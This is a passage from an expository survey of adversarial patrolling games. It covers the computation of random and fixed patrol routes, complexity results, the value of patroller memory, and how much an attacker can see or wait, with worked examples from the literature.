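| Arbitrary map | None | 50 places, 30%, or 75 places, 10% | 100 places, 30%, or 166 places, 10% |

The reductions worked best on open perimeters. In a corridor of 200 places, half of them targets, they cut the attacker's options from 20,000 to about 12 on average. Lossless abstraction then left about 15 places, and the solver needed about six minutes. Abstraction could not skip any place on closed perimeters, because a ring has no ends and every place is part of some attack that the attacker might prefer. Agmon and colleagues' method for uniform rings is much faster where it applies.

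Two of the article's claims go further than its detailed results support. It gives the limit for closed perimeters as 84 places with targets at 50% of them, but its timings for 84 places stop at 30%. For the whole method, it claims 75 places and 15 targets without loss, and 166 places and 30 targets with it, but the largest map and the largest number of targets in each pair come from different tests. The 75-place maps solved without loss had about eight targets, and the 166-place maps had about 17. The averages also leave out calculations that did not finish, so they understate how long a typical map of that size would take.

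If the attacker has n options left, a general-sum game takes about n times as long to solve as a zero-sum one. On a map of 166 places, 5% of them targets, 79 options were left after lossy abstraction. The zero-sum game took about ten minutes to solve and the general-sum game over 13 hours.

Where Basilico and colleagues could compare the two kinds of abstraction on closed perimeters and arbitrary maps, the lossy kind reduced the share of the targets' total value that the patroller preserved by at most 5% on average. This is a weak test because the attacker can strike only once, so with ten equal targets a patroller who never catches anyone still preserves 90%.

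### Waiting for a place she never visits

Because the programme's constraints cover every place on the map, solving it correctly can still produce an inconsistent solution, in which the attacker waits for the patroller to reach a place that she never visits.

For example, a corridor might have four places, A – X – Y – B, where attacks take two turns. A is worth 10 to both players and B is worth 1. If the patroller ever goes to B, the attacker can successfully attack A at that moment, because the patroller needs three turns to get back. Her best patrol is to move back and forth between A and X, which always protects A but leaves B unprotected, for a loss of 1. But the programme includes a constraint for an attack on A while she is in B, even if she never goes there. Every patrol therefore appears to lose 10, and the programme does not favour the best one.

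If the places that the patroller never visits contain no targets, Basilico and colleagues repair the solution by deleting those places and solving the game again. If those places contain targets, the method drops one target at a time from the set that she protects. The attacker can then take the dropped target without risk, and the new programme includes this as one of his options. If the solution is still inconsistent, the method drops another target, and in the end it keeps the best consistent patrol. In the corridor, dropping B leaves A – X – Y, where she can protect A completely, and the calculated loss is 1, which is correct.

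The article proves that this search finds the best solution if it can solve each programme exactly. It also proves that once a set of targets gives a consistent patrol, no smaller set within it can do better, so the search can skip those smaller sets. In the worst case, it still has to consider nearly every set, and 15 targets form more than 32,000 sets. No inconsistent solutions turned up on the arbitrary maps, but this is weak evidence of how common they are, because every attack in those tests lasted at least as long as the walk from the farthest place. This rules out cases like the corridor.

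### Improving a patrol step by step

Later researchers moved away from solving one large programme. *Regstar* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2021) starts from many random patrols and improves each one separately. For each patrol, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each movement probability would affect the protection, shifts all the probabilities in the direction that helps most, and repeats. This method, gradient ascent, can stop at a patrol that is only locally best, so the algorithm uses many starting points and keeps the best patrol it finds.

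The algorithm also handles walks of any length without adding a place for every turn of the walk, patrollers who sometimes fail to notice an attacker, and patrols with a limited memory. Klaška and colleagues used it on a real network of 18 cash machines in Montreal, which was too large for the best earlier algorithm of its kind. They consider 20 to 30 targets enough for practical purposes, because a single patroller can do little to protect more than that.

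## Fixed routes and the patroller's memory

A fixed route stops every attack if it returns to each target within that target's attack duration, whereas a patroller who moves at random usually leaves the attacker some chance of success. If the route leaves any target unvisited for longer than that, the attacker succeeds every time. This happens when the patroller walks back and forth along the line A – X – B and attacks take three turns.

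Basilico and colleagues look for a fixed route first and turn to random patrols only if the search fails. On maps where a valid route existed, their general method took about a thousand times as long as the route search, and the memoryless patrols it produced did not catch every attacker.

### Searching for a route

The search uses a smaller map that contains only the targets. An arrow joins two targets if a shortest path between them passes no other target, and the arrow's weight is the length of that path in turns. A route is then a list of targets that meets four conditions:

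- The list begins and ends with the same target, so the patroller can repeat it for ever.
- Every target appears at least once.
- An arrow leads from each target on the list to the next.
- The walk between two successive visits to a target never takes longer than an attack there. This includes the gap that runs from the last visit in one round to the first visit in the next.

The length of the list is unknown in advance because a target with a short attack duration may need several visits per round. The algorithm therefore builds the list one target at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck. Before it adds a target, it checks whether the patroller could still visit all the others in time if she took the shortest possible way from there on. Suppose the list starts at P and the algorithm considers Q as the next stop. If the walk from P through Q to a third target R and back to P takes at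 least 16 turns, and an attack on R takes 14, Q cannot come next. Because the check assumes the shortest possible way, it never rejects a step that could lead to a valid route.

Basilico and colleagues tried the search on 1,000 random maps of each size, with up to 500 targets. The best version gave an answer within ten minutes on 90% of the largest maps, taking 5.5 seconds on average when it did. However, most of these maps were probably easy. Attack durations ranged up to 2n² times the longest distance between two targets, where n is the number of targets, while a simple tour of all the targets takes at most n times that distance. The chance that a given attack is shorter than such a tour is therefore only about 1 in 2n. On about three maps in five, no attack is that short, so any simple tour protects every target. The search found a route on almost the same share of the maps where it finished,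 58% to 64%. The tests provide little evidence of how well the search works when attack durations are tight.

### How long a route can be

The 2012 article claims that deciding whether a valid route exists is NP-complete. This means that the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The second part of the claim is correct. Suppose that every arrow takes one turn and every attack takes as many turns as there are targets. A valid route must then visit each target exactly once per round, and deciding whether such a round trip exists is the Hamiltonian circuit problem, which is known to be NP-complete.

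The other half needs valid routes to be short enough to check quickly. Basilico and colleagues argue that if any valid route exists, there is one that lasts no longer than the longest attack duration. *The CR-UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete* (Ho and Ouaknine, 2014) studies the same problem for drones that must keep revisiting a set of sites, and gives a counterexample with only four targets. The bound allows at most ten stops per round, but the shortest valid route has 11, in the order 3, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1. Ho and Ouaknine confirmed this with a model checker, a program that explores all possible behaviours of a system.

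The gap can be far larger than one stop. Drucker, Ho and colleagues, in *Cyclic-Routing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe a family of maps on which it grows without limit. One member of the family has nine targets arranged in a loop:

- From the top of the loop, the patroller passes through one of two parallel rooms to a junction.
- From the junction, she passes through one of three parallel rooms to the bottom.
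- From the bottom, she returns to the top by way of a midpoint.

Each step from the top to the bottom takes one turn, and each half of the way back takes two, so a lap takes eight turns. An attack on the top, the junction, the bottom or the midpoint also takes eight turns, so the patroller must keep going round without a detour. An attack on one of the two parallel rooms takes 16 turns, or two laps, so she must alternate between them. An attack on one of the three parallel rooms takes 24 turns, or three laps, so she must visit them in rotation. The whole pattern repeats only after six laps, or 48 turns, but according to the 2012 bound, 24 turns should be enough.

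In the proof of that bound, the patroller can close the route once she has visited every target and returned to the start. Here she could do this after three laps, visiting the first room of the pair, then the second, then the first again. But if she repeats those three laps, she visits the first room twice in a row, and three laps pass between visits to the second. That is long enough for an attack there, which takes two laps.

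Adding a group of five rooms, and adjusting the other distances and durations to match, lengthens the pattern to 30 laps. With ten groups whose sizes are the first ten prime numbers, the map has 141 targets and the shortest route takes about 6.5 billion laps, although no attack lasts longer than 29 laps. A written list of this route would be enormous, but the patroller could follow it easily by always entering the room she has left alone for longest.

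Long routes do not by themselves show that the problem lies outside NP, since there might be another quick way to check an answer. Ho and Ouaknine prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even for a single patroller. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe that it is larger, though no one has proved it. If they are right, the patrolling problem lies outside NP.

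Limited memory is enough because the future of a patrol depends only on where the patroller is and how long each target has waited. A program can explore routes by storing only this situation, without the route that led to it. There are finitely many such situations, so an endless valid patrol must eventually repeat one, and the patroller can then repeat the part of the route between the two occurrences forever.

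Ho and Ouaknine show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by starting from a known PSPACE-complete problem about endless rounds of true-or-false choices, where the same conditions link each round to the next. They build a map on which each lap stands for a round. The direction the patroller takes across a part of the map stands for true or false, and the attack durations are chosen to keep her choices in one lap consistent with those in the next. Visiting a set of places once each before their deadlines is only NP-complete, so the extra difficulty comes from having to keep visiting them forever.

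### What the search can still establish

The 2012 search checks every condition before it returns a route, so any route it returns is valid. Its reports that no route exists are less reliable, because the fastest versions abandon any list that lasts longer than the longest attack duration. On the nine-target map, they would miss the six-lap route.

Removing this cut-off would not repair the search, because the search also abandons a list the first time the list returns to its starting point with every target covered, if the route is not valid by then. On the nine-target map this happens after three or four laps, depending on the starting point, and never after six. The algorithm would report that no route exists, and the patroller would get a random patrol instead. If she kept to the loop but chose her rooms at random, she would catch only about 70% of attacks on the three parallel rooms.

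In some cases, it is certain that no valid route exists. The algorithm first checks, for each target as a starting point, whether any next step could work. If no step works for one of them, there is no valid route of any length. A route can also be ruled out by adding up the time the targets require. A target whose attacks take d turns needs at least one visit in every d turns, which uses at least 1/d of the patroller's time. If these fractions add up to more than 1 across all targets, no route exists. Brázdil and colleagues prove a stronger result for maps where every place is a target. Whatever strategy the patroller uses, her capture probability cannot exceed 1 divided by the sum of these fractions.

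For the cases in between, Drucker and colleagues suggest running a general-purpose solver that looks for a route alongside a separate algorithm that tries to prove none exists.

### What memory adds

On the line with d = 4, the best memoryless patrol uses a fair coin to choose which end to visit next, and it catches three in four attackers who see only the patroller's current position. The walk A, X, B, X catches all of them, but she must remember which end she visited last.

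Remembering the last end is not always enough. Kůr and colleagues give the example of a hall with three rooms around it, where each move takes one turn. If attacks take six turns in every room, the patroller can visit the rooms in rotation. If attacks instead take four turns in room 1 and eight in rooms 2 and 3, she has to go back to room 1 after every visit to another room, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3. When she leaves room 1, she needs to know whether she came from room 2 or room 3, so she has to remember this while she is in room 1, even though she has no choice to make there.

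Memory can help even when no fixed route works. Gatti's guard, who could reach any of three houses in one turn, caught 5/9 of the robbers by choosing a house at random each time. Brázdil and colleagues show that she does better if she keeps track of whether the current turn is odd or even. On even turns, she visits house 1 with probability 0.618 and house 3 otherwise. On odd turns, she visits house 2 with probability 0.618 and house 3 otherwise. A robbery takes two turns, one even and one odd, so she has one chance of 0.618 to catch a robber in house 1 or house 2. She has two chances of 0.382 to catch a robber in house 3, which together also give 0.618. Brázdil and colleagues prove that this is the best possible patrol. The example disproves the 2012 article's claim that memory is useless on maps where every place is one move from every other.

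| Map | Attack durations | Capture probability without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with two ends | 4, 4 | 75% | 100% |
| Hall with three rooms | 6, 6, 6 | 70% | 100% |
| Hall with three rooms | 4, 8, 8 | 71% | 100% |
| Three houses, one turn apart | 2, 2, 2 | 56% | 62% |

### How much a memoryless patrol loses

Basilico and colleagues measure the loss from patrolling without memory by efficiency, which is the value that the memoryless patrol preserves on average divided by the value that the best patrol with memory preserves. They prove that the best memoryless patrol always has an efficiency of at least one half. If its efficiency were lower, an attacker would be taking a target worth more than half the total, and the patroller could do better by guarding that target alone.

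Long corridors come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose a corridor has two equally valuable targets, one at each end, and an attack takes exactly as long as a walk to the far end and back. A patroller who walks back and forth catches every attacker. One who tosses a fair coin to choose her direction at every place between the ends catches 75% of attackers in a corridor of three places but only 36% in a corridor of five, and the best memoryless patrol catches almost nobody when the corridor is very long. The patroller's efficiency still does not fall below one half, because the attacker can take only one of the two targets.

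The score of a patrol that catches nobody rises with the number of targets. With 15 equal targets, it is 14/15, or about 93%. A score of 99% then means that the patroller loses 15% of one target's value per attack on average, so she catches 85% of attackers. With 30 equal targets, a score of 99% means that she catches 70%.

Basilico and colleagues tested maps of 40 to 75 places, with attack durations just long enough to allow a fixed route that needs memory. Without lossy abstraction, the memoryless patrols had an average efficiency of at least 99% at every map size and density of targets. With lossy abstraction, the lowest average was about 85%, on maps of 50 places with two or three targets (5% of places). Even at that efficiency, the patroller would have caught only between 54% and 70% of attackers if the targets were equal in value, which they generally were not.

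The high scores without lossy abstraction are hard to explain on the smallest maps. A 40-place map with targets at 5% of places has two targets, so the patroller never needs to leave the shortest path between them, and the map is in effect a corridor. The shortest such corridor is the line with d = 4, where a memoryless patrol scores 87.5% if the targets are equal, but the reported average for the 40-place maps is 99.7%. Abstraction may account for part of the difference, because its longer moves give the patroller a little memory. Very unequal targets would also raise the score. The article gives no capture probabilities that would settle the question.

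### Patrols with a finite memory

A patroller with finite memory is like a guard who carries a card with a number on it. Each turn, she chooses her next place and writes a new number, with fixed probabilities that depend on her current place and number. A pair of place and number is called a state. On the line, two numbers are enough. At X, she goes on to B if the number is 1 and to A if it is 2.

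Kučera and Lamser introduced patrols of this kind in 2016 as regular strategies. Regular strategies include every patrol that depends on the last few places the patroller visited, since the number can encode those places. They also include patrols that no record of recent places can describe, such as the best patrol of five targets, where the number encodes her position in each of two rotations.

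Brázdil and colleagues prove that a patroller with finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the best patrol, and their proof gives an algorithm for finding such a patrol. At any moment, the attacker can exploit only the patroller's chances of reaching each place within the next few turns, which the algorithm lists in a table. Small changes to these chances change the protection only slightly, so the algorithm can round them. This leaves finitely many tables, and the algorithm works out which of them can follow one another for ever.

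The running time grows exponentially with the size of the game, and there is reason to expect that no fast method exists. Suppose a map has n places, all of them targets, and every attack takes n turns. If a round trip visits each place exactly once, the patroller can catch every attacker by repeating it. If there is no such round trip, the attacker can always succeed with probability at least 1/n. A fast program that could estimate the best capture probability to within less than 1/n would therefore solve the Hamiltonian circuit problem quickly, which would make every problem in NP quickly solvable.

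The PSPACE result is stronger but applies to a narrower question. Brázdil and colleagues point out that it rules out fast methods only for finding patrols that are perfect or within a margin of perfect that shrinks exponentially as the map grows. The problem may be easier for a guard who accepts a 1% chance of failure.

### Deciding where the memory goes

In practice, researchers compute finite-memory patrols with gradient methods like the one Klaška and colleagues used for the cash machines. The algorithm treats every state as a separate place. Researchers must first choose how many numbers the patroller may use in each place. The algorithm cannot find the best patrol if there are too few, but if there are too many it becomes slow and often stops at a poor patrol. According to Kůr and colleagues, when every place gets the same amount of memory, existing algorithms are overloaded at about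 ten numbers per place.

Their own method starts without memory and adds it where the attacker's best options call for opposite changes to the patroller's odds. On the line with d = 4, the best memoryless patrol catches only half of all attackers, because their attacker also sees which way the patroller has turned. At p = ½, A and B are equally good targets. Raising p helps against an attack on A but hurts equally against an attack on B, and lowering it does the reverse. Gradient ascent stops there, since no small change to the odds helps against both. The program then gives X a second memory state, so that the patroller can favour A in one state and B in the other. When the algorithm runs again, it can find the perfect walk back and forth.

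On larger maps, the program collects every attack that does at least 75% as much damage as the worst one. For each state, it works out which outgoing moves should become more or less likely to counter each of these attacks, which gives one pattern of pluses and minuses per attack. It then gives the state one number for each distinct pattern, optimises the odds again, and repeats the process until the patrol stops improving. If the optional cap on the number of states is used, the program keeps the patterns that belong to the most damaging attacks.

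Kůr and colleagues compared the automatic method with two simpler rules on more than 50 maps. One rule gives every place the same number of states. The other gives each place as many states as it has exits, exactly enough for a tour that uses each exit once. They ran each combination of map and rule 200 times from random starting points, limiting each run to three minutes and the automatic method to 300 states.

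In the office buildings used in these tests, an attack takes exactly as long as the shortest tour of the building, so a patrol that wastes even one turn per round is imperfect. Four memory values per place are enough in principle for a perfect tour. On one floor, giving every place the same number of values (four or more) led to the perfect tour, though more slowly as the number grew. On two floors, no uniform setting found it within the time limit, but the automatic method and the rule based on exits both did.

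Kůr and colleagues designed another group of maps, larger versions of the hall with unequal rooms, to defeat the rule based on exits. In one of them, the hall has four rooms. An attack takes four turns in one room and 12 in each of the others. The perfect route needs six states in the hall, which has only four exits, and three in the room the patroller visits most often. The automatic method consistently found the perfect patrol on this map.

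On 33-place maps of open terrain, extra memory did not help, and the rule based on exits created so many states that the algorithm no longer found good patrols. The automatic method avoided this problem by keeping the memory small. But it did worse than the rule based on exits on an airport with 19 halls, where the damage from an attack grows until the attack is detected. Kůr and colleagues attribute this to slow progress in the early stage without memory, and suggest that limiting the damage might help.

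These results support using the method as a practical rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best patrol, and a cap on the number of states can rule out a perfect one. On the looped map with groups of two, three and five rooms, a perfect patrol needs 240 states, which fits under the cap of 300. Adding a fourth group of seven rooms raises the requirement to 2,100.

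## What the attacker can see

Basilico and colleagues compute their patrols against an attacker who knows the patroller's strategy and can see where she is. These are separate advantages. Knowing the strategy means knowing the odds with which she chooses each move. Seeing her means knowing where she is when he decides to strike. Published models give the attacker different amounts of each:

- Kůr and colleagues let him know the strategy, see the patroller's place and see where she is going as soon as she sets off.
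- In the 2012 model, he knows the strategy and sees her place, but not the move she is making as he strikes.
- Alpern and Katsikas (2018), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, have him wait at the target he means to attack, where he sees her only when she is there too.
- Mellor and colleagues let him know her schedule but never her place.
- Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, have him choose a place and a time without observing anything.

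### How sight reverses a ranking

On the line A–X–B, where an attack takes three turns, the patroller can walk back and forth or toss a fair coin at X to decide which way to go. If the attacker watches her, she catches no attacks by walking back and forth and half of them by tossing the coin.

Now suppose the attacker cannot see the patroller and strikes an end room at a random moment. The fixed walk brings her to that room once every four turns, and the attack lasts three, so she catches him with probability ¾. If she chooses ends by coin flip, her chance depends on where she is when he strikes. Half the time she is in X and can choose an end twice before he finishes, so her chance is ¾. Otherwise she is in an end room and can choose only once, so her chance is ½. The average is ⅝, so the fixed walk is now the better patrol. No other patrol beats it, because the reasoning behind John and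 colleagues' upper limit, which is also ¾ here, applies to every patrol.

The fixed walk works only if the attacker does not know when the patroller set out. If he knows that she leaves A at midnight and takes a minute per step, he can work out where she is at any time without seeing her, so she has to start at a random point in her round.

If one attacker in five can watch the patroller, both patrols catch 60% of attackers. If more can watch, the coin is better. She could compromise by remembering which end she came from and carrying on through X to the other end with probability c, where c is between ½ and 1. She then catches 1 − c of the attackers who watch and (2 + c)/4 of those who do not. For each percentage point she gains against attackers who cannot watch, she loses four against those who can, so one of the two original patrols is always at least as good as the compromise.

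### Seeing the next move

Seeing the next move matters most on maps where a move can take many turns, because the patroller has then committed to a long walk. The attacker in Kůr and colleagues' model gains nothing by waiting until she is partway along. He also sees her memory, so if she is the guard who carries a numbered card, he can read the number even if she changes it at random.

When every move takes one turn, an attacker who sees the patroller's next move in effect leaves her one turn less to catch him. He knows she will not be at his target on the first turn of the attack, so she can surprise him only on the remaining turns. This is why the coin's guarantee on the line falls from ¾ to ½ when attacks take four turns. When attacks take three turns, she has only one chance at the worst moment anyway, so she loses nothing. The table gives the capture probabilities for both patrols.

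| What the attacker sees | Fixed walk, d = 3 | Coin, d = 3 | Fixed walk, d = 4 | Coin, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her place and her next move | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Her place | 0 | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| Nothing (he strikes at a random moment) | ¾ | ⅝ | 1 | ¾ |

### A patroller in uniform

In the 1970s, New York City put a uniformed policeman on every subway train. At first the officers walked back and forth through the ten cars. Alpern and Katsikas point out that a mugger in an end car could start as soon as the officer left and have 17 turns without him there, where a turn is the time it takes to walk from one car to the next.

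In this model, the attacker has limited sight. He waits at his target and counts how many turns the patroller has been away, starting again whenever she returns. He attacks when the count reaches a number he has chosen. He has already seen that she is absent on the turn when the attack begins. The patroller has no memory, except in one variant.

On the line A–X–B, a patroller who never stands still reveals her position even to an attacker who can see only A. One turn after leaving A she is in X, and if she has not returned after two turns, she must be in B. She can confuse him only by sometimes staying in X.

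Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2019), in a later paper also called *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, solve the game for a hall with any number of rooms around it. They prove that striking in the second turn of the patroller's absence is always optimal for the attacker. In the first turn she is certainly in the hall and could come straight back, while in the second she is more likely to be in another room than at any other time. The attacker's rule holds whatever odds she uses to choose her moves, so on this map he doesn't need to have learned her strategy. The patroller should never stay in a room for two turns in a row.

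If an attack takes an odd number of turns, she should also never stay in the hall. Her chance of catching him then equals the one Duan and colleagues' formula gives against an attacker who sees her everywhere. Seeing her next move as well would not lower it, so a wider view does not help him here. When the number of turns is even, she can benefit from what he cannot see. On the line with attacks of four turns, she catches 54% of attackers if she stays in X with probability 0.18 each turn, compared with 50% if she never stands still. With attacks of two turns, staying in X raises the figure from zero to 17%.

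Alpern and colleagues also measure the effect of the uniform by comparing these results with those of a memoryless patroller whom the attacker cannot see. With many rooms and attacks of two turns, the uniform cuts her chance of catching him to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. When she is in the hall, she stays there about half the time, which halves her chance of entering the right room next. And because he waits for the second turn, there is only about an even chance that she is in the hall when he strikes. The effect is smaller for longer attacks. With many rooms and an odd number of turns, m, the uniform reduces her captures by a fraction 1/m, which is a third for attacks of three turns and a ninth for attacks of nine.

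One paper concludes that police probably wear uniforms to deter attacks rather than to catch attackers. Its model can't test this, because the attacker in the model always attacks.

The rule of striking in the second turn is specific to the hall and its rooms. In Alpern and Katsikas's numerical results for attacks lasting an even number of turns, the attacker's best wait is four turns on a line of four places and eight or ten on a line of five. The best wait can also change when the patroller has some memory. In a hall with three rooms and attacks of two turns, a patroller who remembers whether she has just arrived in the hall catches 13.6% of attackers instead of 10.1%. The attacker's best wait is then two or three turns, depending on the odds she uses to choose her moves, so he has to know those odds.

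Alpern and Katsikas also let the attacker see slightly more. On a ring of four rooms around a hall, with attacks that take two turns, he could see which way the patroller leaves his room. If she takes this into account, her chance of catching him falls only from 16.95% to 16.67%. If she keeps her old movement probabilities, it falls to about 13%, because he can wait to attack until she leaves through the hall.

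### Attackers who never see her

Mellor and colleagues study attacks that do harm until someone discovers them, such as a listening device in an office. The patroller can search each location for as long as she likes, and while she searches location i she discovers an attack there at rate λᵢ. She wants to minimize the average time to discovery at the location where it is longest. The attacker may know her schedule but not where she is in it, so he is equally likely to arrive at any point in her round.

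If travel takes no time, she can divide her effort between the locations in fixed proportions. If she spends a share r of her effort at a location with rate λ, discovery takes 1/(rλ) on average. Since the attacker chooses the location where discovery takes longest, she should make the average time equal everywhere by giving each location a share inversely proportional to its rate. The average time to discovery is then the sum of 1/λ over all the locations. Suppose that a continuous search takes one hour on average to find a device in a vault and two hours in an office. She should spend a third of her effort on the vault and two thirds on the office, and she would find a device in either after three hours on average. She should also spread her effort evenly over time, because long gaps between bursts of searching lengthen the average wait. Seeing where she is would not help the attacker, because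 she can reach any location at once, and it did not help against Gatti's guard for the same reason.

When travel takes time, the patroller leaves some locations unattended while she walks. Mellor and colleagues compare a simple cycle, in which she searches each location once per round, with a sweep, in which she searches locations on the way out and again on the way back. On a line, the best sweep always beats the best simple cycle. With three locations an hour apart and a discovery rate of one per hour, the longest average time to discovery is 5.66 hours with the sweep and 5.93 with the cycle. Neither pattern is best on every layout. On a ring where two pairs of locations lie far apart, searching both locations of a pair twice before crossing to the other pair cuts that time from 21.4 hours to 16.5.

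All these patterns are predictable and depend on the attacker not seeing them. With two locations an hour apart and the same discovery rate at both, the best simple cycle searches each location for 2.7 hours at a time. By the paper's formulas, an attacker who arrives at a random moment stays hidden for 3.3 hours on average, while one who starts as soon as he sees the patroller leave stays hidden for about 6 hours.

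In *Patrolling games*, the attacker never sees the patroller and needs m turns to complete an attack. If a round trip can visit each of the n places on the map exactly once, and m is less than n, her best chance of catching him is m/n. She achieves it by starting at a random point on the trip and repeating it. She cannot do better if he picks a place at random, because she can visit at most m places during the attack. On a ring of four places with attacks of three turns, the round trip catches three quarters of attackers who cannot see her. It catches none of Alpern and Katsikas's attackers, who attack a place as she leaves it, while a random walk round the ring catches half of them.

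*Continuous Patrolling Games* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2020) models an attacker who can strike anywhere along a network of roads or pipes. If a round trip covers every road exactly once, the patroller's chance of catching an attack is the time the attack lasts divided by the time the trip takes. On a ring that takes an hour to walk round, she catches half of all attacks that last half an hour. On a line of the same length, her chance falls to a third because she has to double back at the ends.

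### What people did with more information

Agmon, Sadov and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, study patrols facing an attacker who knows more or less than the patrol assumes. Their robots move around a closed fence, evenly spaced and all in the same direction. At each time step, they either continue with probability p or all reverse together, which takes at least one time step. An earlier algorithm, MaxiMin, chooses the p that maximizes the chance of detection at the weakest segment of the fence. This is a suitable defence against an attacker who knows p and sees the robots.

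An attacker with no knowledge enters at a random segment, so the robots should maximise the average chance of detection instead. The paper proves that they should then never reverse direction, even if reversing takes only one turn, because it takes them back over ground they have just covered. In one example, there are 12 segments between neighbouring robots and an intruder needs 11 turns to get through. The fixed patrol catches every intruder in 11 of the segments and none in the twelfth, for an average of 92%. MaxiMin raises the chance of detection in the weakest segment to 43% but lowers the average to 57.5%. On these figures, MaxiMin is the better choice if more than about 44% of intruders have full knowledge, compared with one in five on the line.

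Agmon and colleagues then asked 68 computer science students to play the intruder against four simulated robots. The students chose where to enter in three stages: after seeing a still picture, after watching the robots for five seconds, and during three minutes of repeated attempts in which they saw whether they had succeeded. The fixed patrol caught the most intruders in the first stage. In the second stage, the three patrols had similar averages, though the worst result for Combine, a compromise algorithm, was better than the fixed patrol's. MaxiMin did best in the third stage. Where Combine chose a fixed patrol, it caught 30% or more of the intruders over the full three minutes, but only 20% after the first 30 seconds.

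Even with only a still picture, the students mostly picked one of the two middle segments rather than choosing at random. But the picture showed which way the robots were facing, and in the case with 12 segments and 11 turns, 28% of the students chose the last segment, the only one where the fixed patrol never catches anyone. The fixed patrol therefore did worse than predicted for a random attacker. MaxiMin's results stayed above its theoretical minimum in all three stages. The students were doing coursework, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a determined intruder would use the same few seconds.

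### Visible patrollers at no cost

In Lin's *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2020), the defender does no worse when the attacker can see the patrollers. The defender sends patrollers one after another from a base around a closed perimeter, with a limit on the average number per hour. The attacker waits at a point on the perimeter, watches the patrollers go by and chooses when to attack. Each patroller who passes during the attack has a fixed probability of detecting it.

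Suppose that a patroller leaves every 20 minutes on average, an attack takes 10 minutes, and a passing patroller always notices it. If patrollers leave exactly every 20 minutes, an attacker who strikes just after one has passed always succeeds. If they leave at completely random times, past departures don't help predict the next, but several patrollers sometimes pass during one attack and none during another, so they catch only about 39% of attackers. Lin's solution is to toss a fair coin every 10 minutes to decide whether to send a patroller. Every attack then spans exactly one toss, so the patrollers catch half of all attackers, whatever the attackers have seen. Patrollers could not do better even if they were invisible, because on average only half a patroller passes during an attack.

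The same method works with more patrollers. If an average of 3.2 pass during an attack, the defender should schedule them so that every attack meets three for certain and a fourth with probability 0.2.

The attacker learns nothing useful because a patroller who has passed him does not turn back, and the next departure depends on a new toss. In the museum, by contrast, the guard he has just watched leave is the next one to arrive. Lin's result also depends on the attacker seeing only his own stretch of the perimeter. If he could see all of it, he could strike when nobody was close enough to reach him in time. Lin leaves attackers with accomplices elsewhere on the perimeter to future work.

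Lin also considers a shift with a fixed number of patrollers, where the attacker can gain a little by counting them. Suppose 36 patrollers go out over 10 hours and 40 minutes, an attack takes 10 minutes, and the attacker can stay in hiding for 80 minutes. Lin bounds the chance of catching him between 51% and 56%. It would be 56% if he learned nothing by counting.

### Whether to assume full sight

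The main reason to plan for an attacker who sees everything is that doing so guarantees a minimum rate of detection against any attacker. He can always ignore what he sees and follow the plan of someone who sees less, so a patrol that catches half of the attackers with full sight catches at least half of any others. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2014) defends random patrols on this ground, since their minimum holds even against an opponent who knows the algorithm and the robots' positions. Also, in the uniformed patroller problem, an attacker who can see only his own room is often nearly as dangerous as one who can see the whole building, so establishing that he has a poor view may not help much.

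Planning for a fully informed attacker lowers the catch rate when attackers are actually blind. The loss is modest on the line, where the coin catches ⅝ of them and the fixed walk ¾. It is much larger in the perimeter example, where the average falls from 92% to 57.5%. In *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol*, Agmon, Kraus and colleagues argue that a real attacker's knowledge lies somewhere between none and full, partly because it depends on how long he has had to watch.

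When the two sides value the targets differently, the guarantee can fail against a thief who can't see the guard, as it can against a clumsy one. Suppose again that the thief has a buyer, and that an attack takes three turns. A is worth 2 to him and 1 to the museum, while B is worth 1 to him and 2 to the museum. If he can see the guard, her best patrol is to turn towards A just under two times out of three, and the museum loses about ⅓ on average.

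Now suppose the thief knows these odds but cannot see the guard, and strikes at a random moment. She would catch him about 7/9 of the time in A and 4/9 of the time in B. He expects to gain about 4/9 from A and 5/9 from B, so he chooses B, and the museum loses about 10/9, more than three times as much. The guard can avoid this by turning towards A only 62% of the time. The thief then prefers A whether or not he can see her, and the museum loses 0.38 on average if he can and 0.26 if he cannot.

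## How long the attacker can watch and wait

An attacker who can see the patroller gains most from it if he also has time to wait for the right moment. Basilico and colleagues give him unlimited time, which involves four assumptions:

- Waiting is free. A painting stolen next month is worth as much to him as one stolen tonight, and he runs no risk while he waits outside.
- He has no deadline.
- The patroller never departs from her strategy. She may change her rounds every week, but he knows the rule by which she changes them.
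- He has learned the strategy perfectly before he strikes.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A thief who learned the guards' rounds from a former guard may have only one night to act, while another may have all year but no reliable way to learn the odds.

### Why the worst moment decides

Suppose the guard on the line A–X–B walks back and forth and attacks take four minutes, so she catches every thief. She then adds a ten-minute break in A to each eight-hour night. A thief who enters B at a random minute now succeeds about 2% of the time, but one who waits for the break succeeds every time. Her high average catch rate doesn't protect her from the second thief, because the break recurs every night.

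Brázdil and colleagues show that a best patrol must keep its full probability of capturing the attacker after every history that can occur. If the probability were lower after some history, the attacker could wait to see whether that history occurred and strike if it did. Waiting would not hurt him, since he could still make his usual attack later if it didn't.

Their upper limit on c, the probability of catching any attacker, for maps where every place is a target comes from how the patroller must divide her turns. She must spend at least c/d of them at each target, where d is the attack duration there, and these shares cannot add up to more than 1.

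### Putting a price on delay

Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, in *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2014), object that even a very patient attacker would rather strike sooner, because delay raises his chance of being caught. The patroller would rather he struck later. They therefore multiply the value of an attack by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for every turn that passes. At δ = 0.95, waiting 14 turns roughly halves the value. The attacker would make the same choices if he instead faced a 5% chance each turn of having to give up with nothing.

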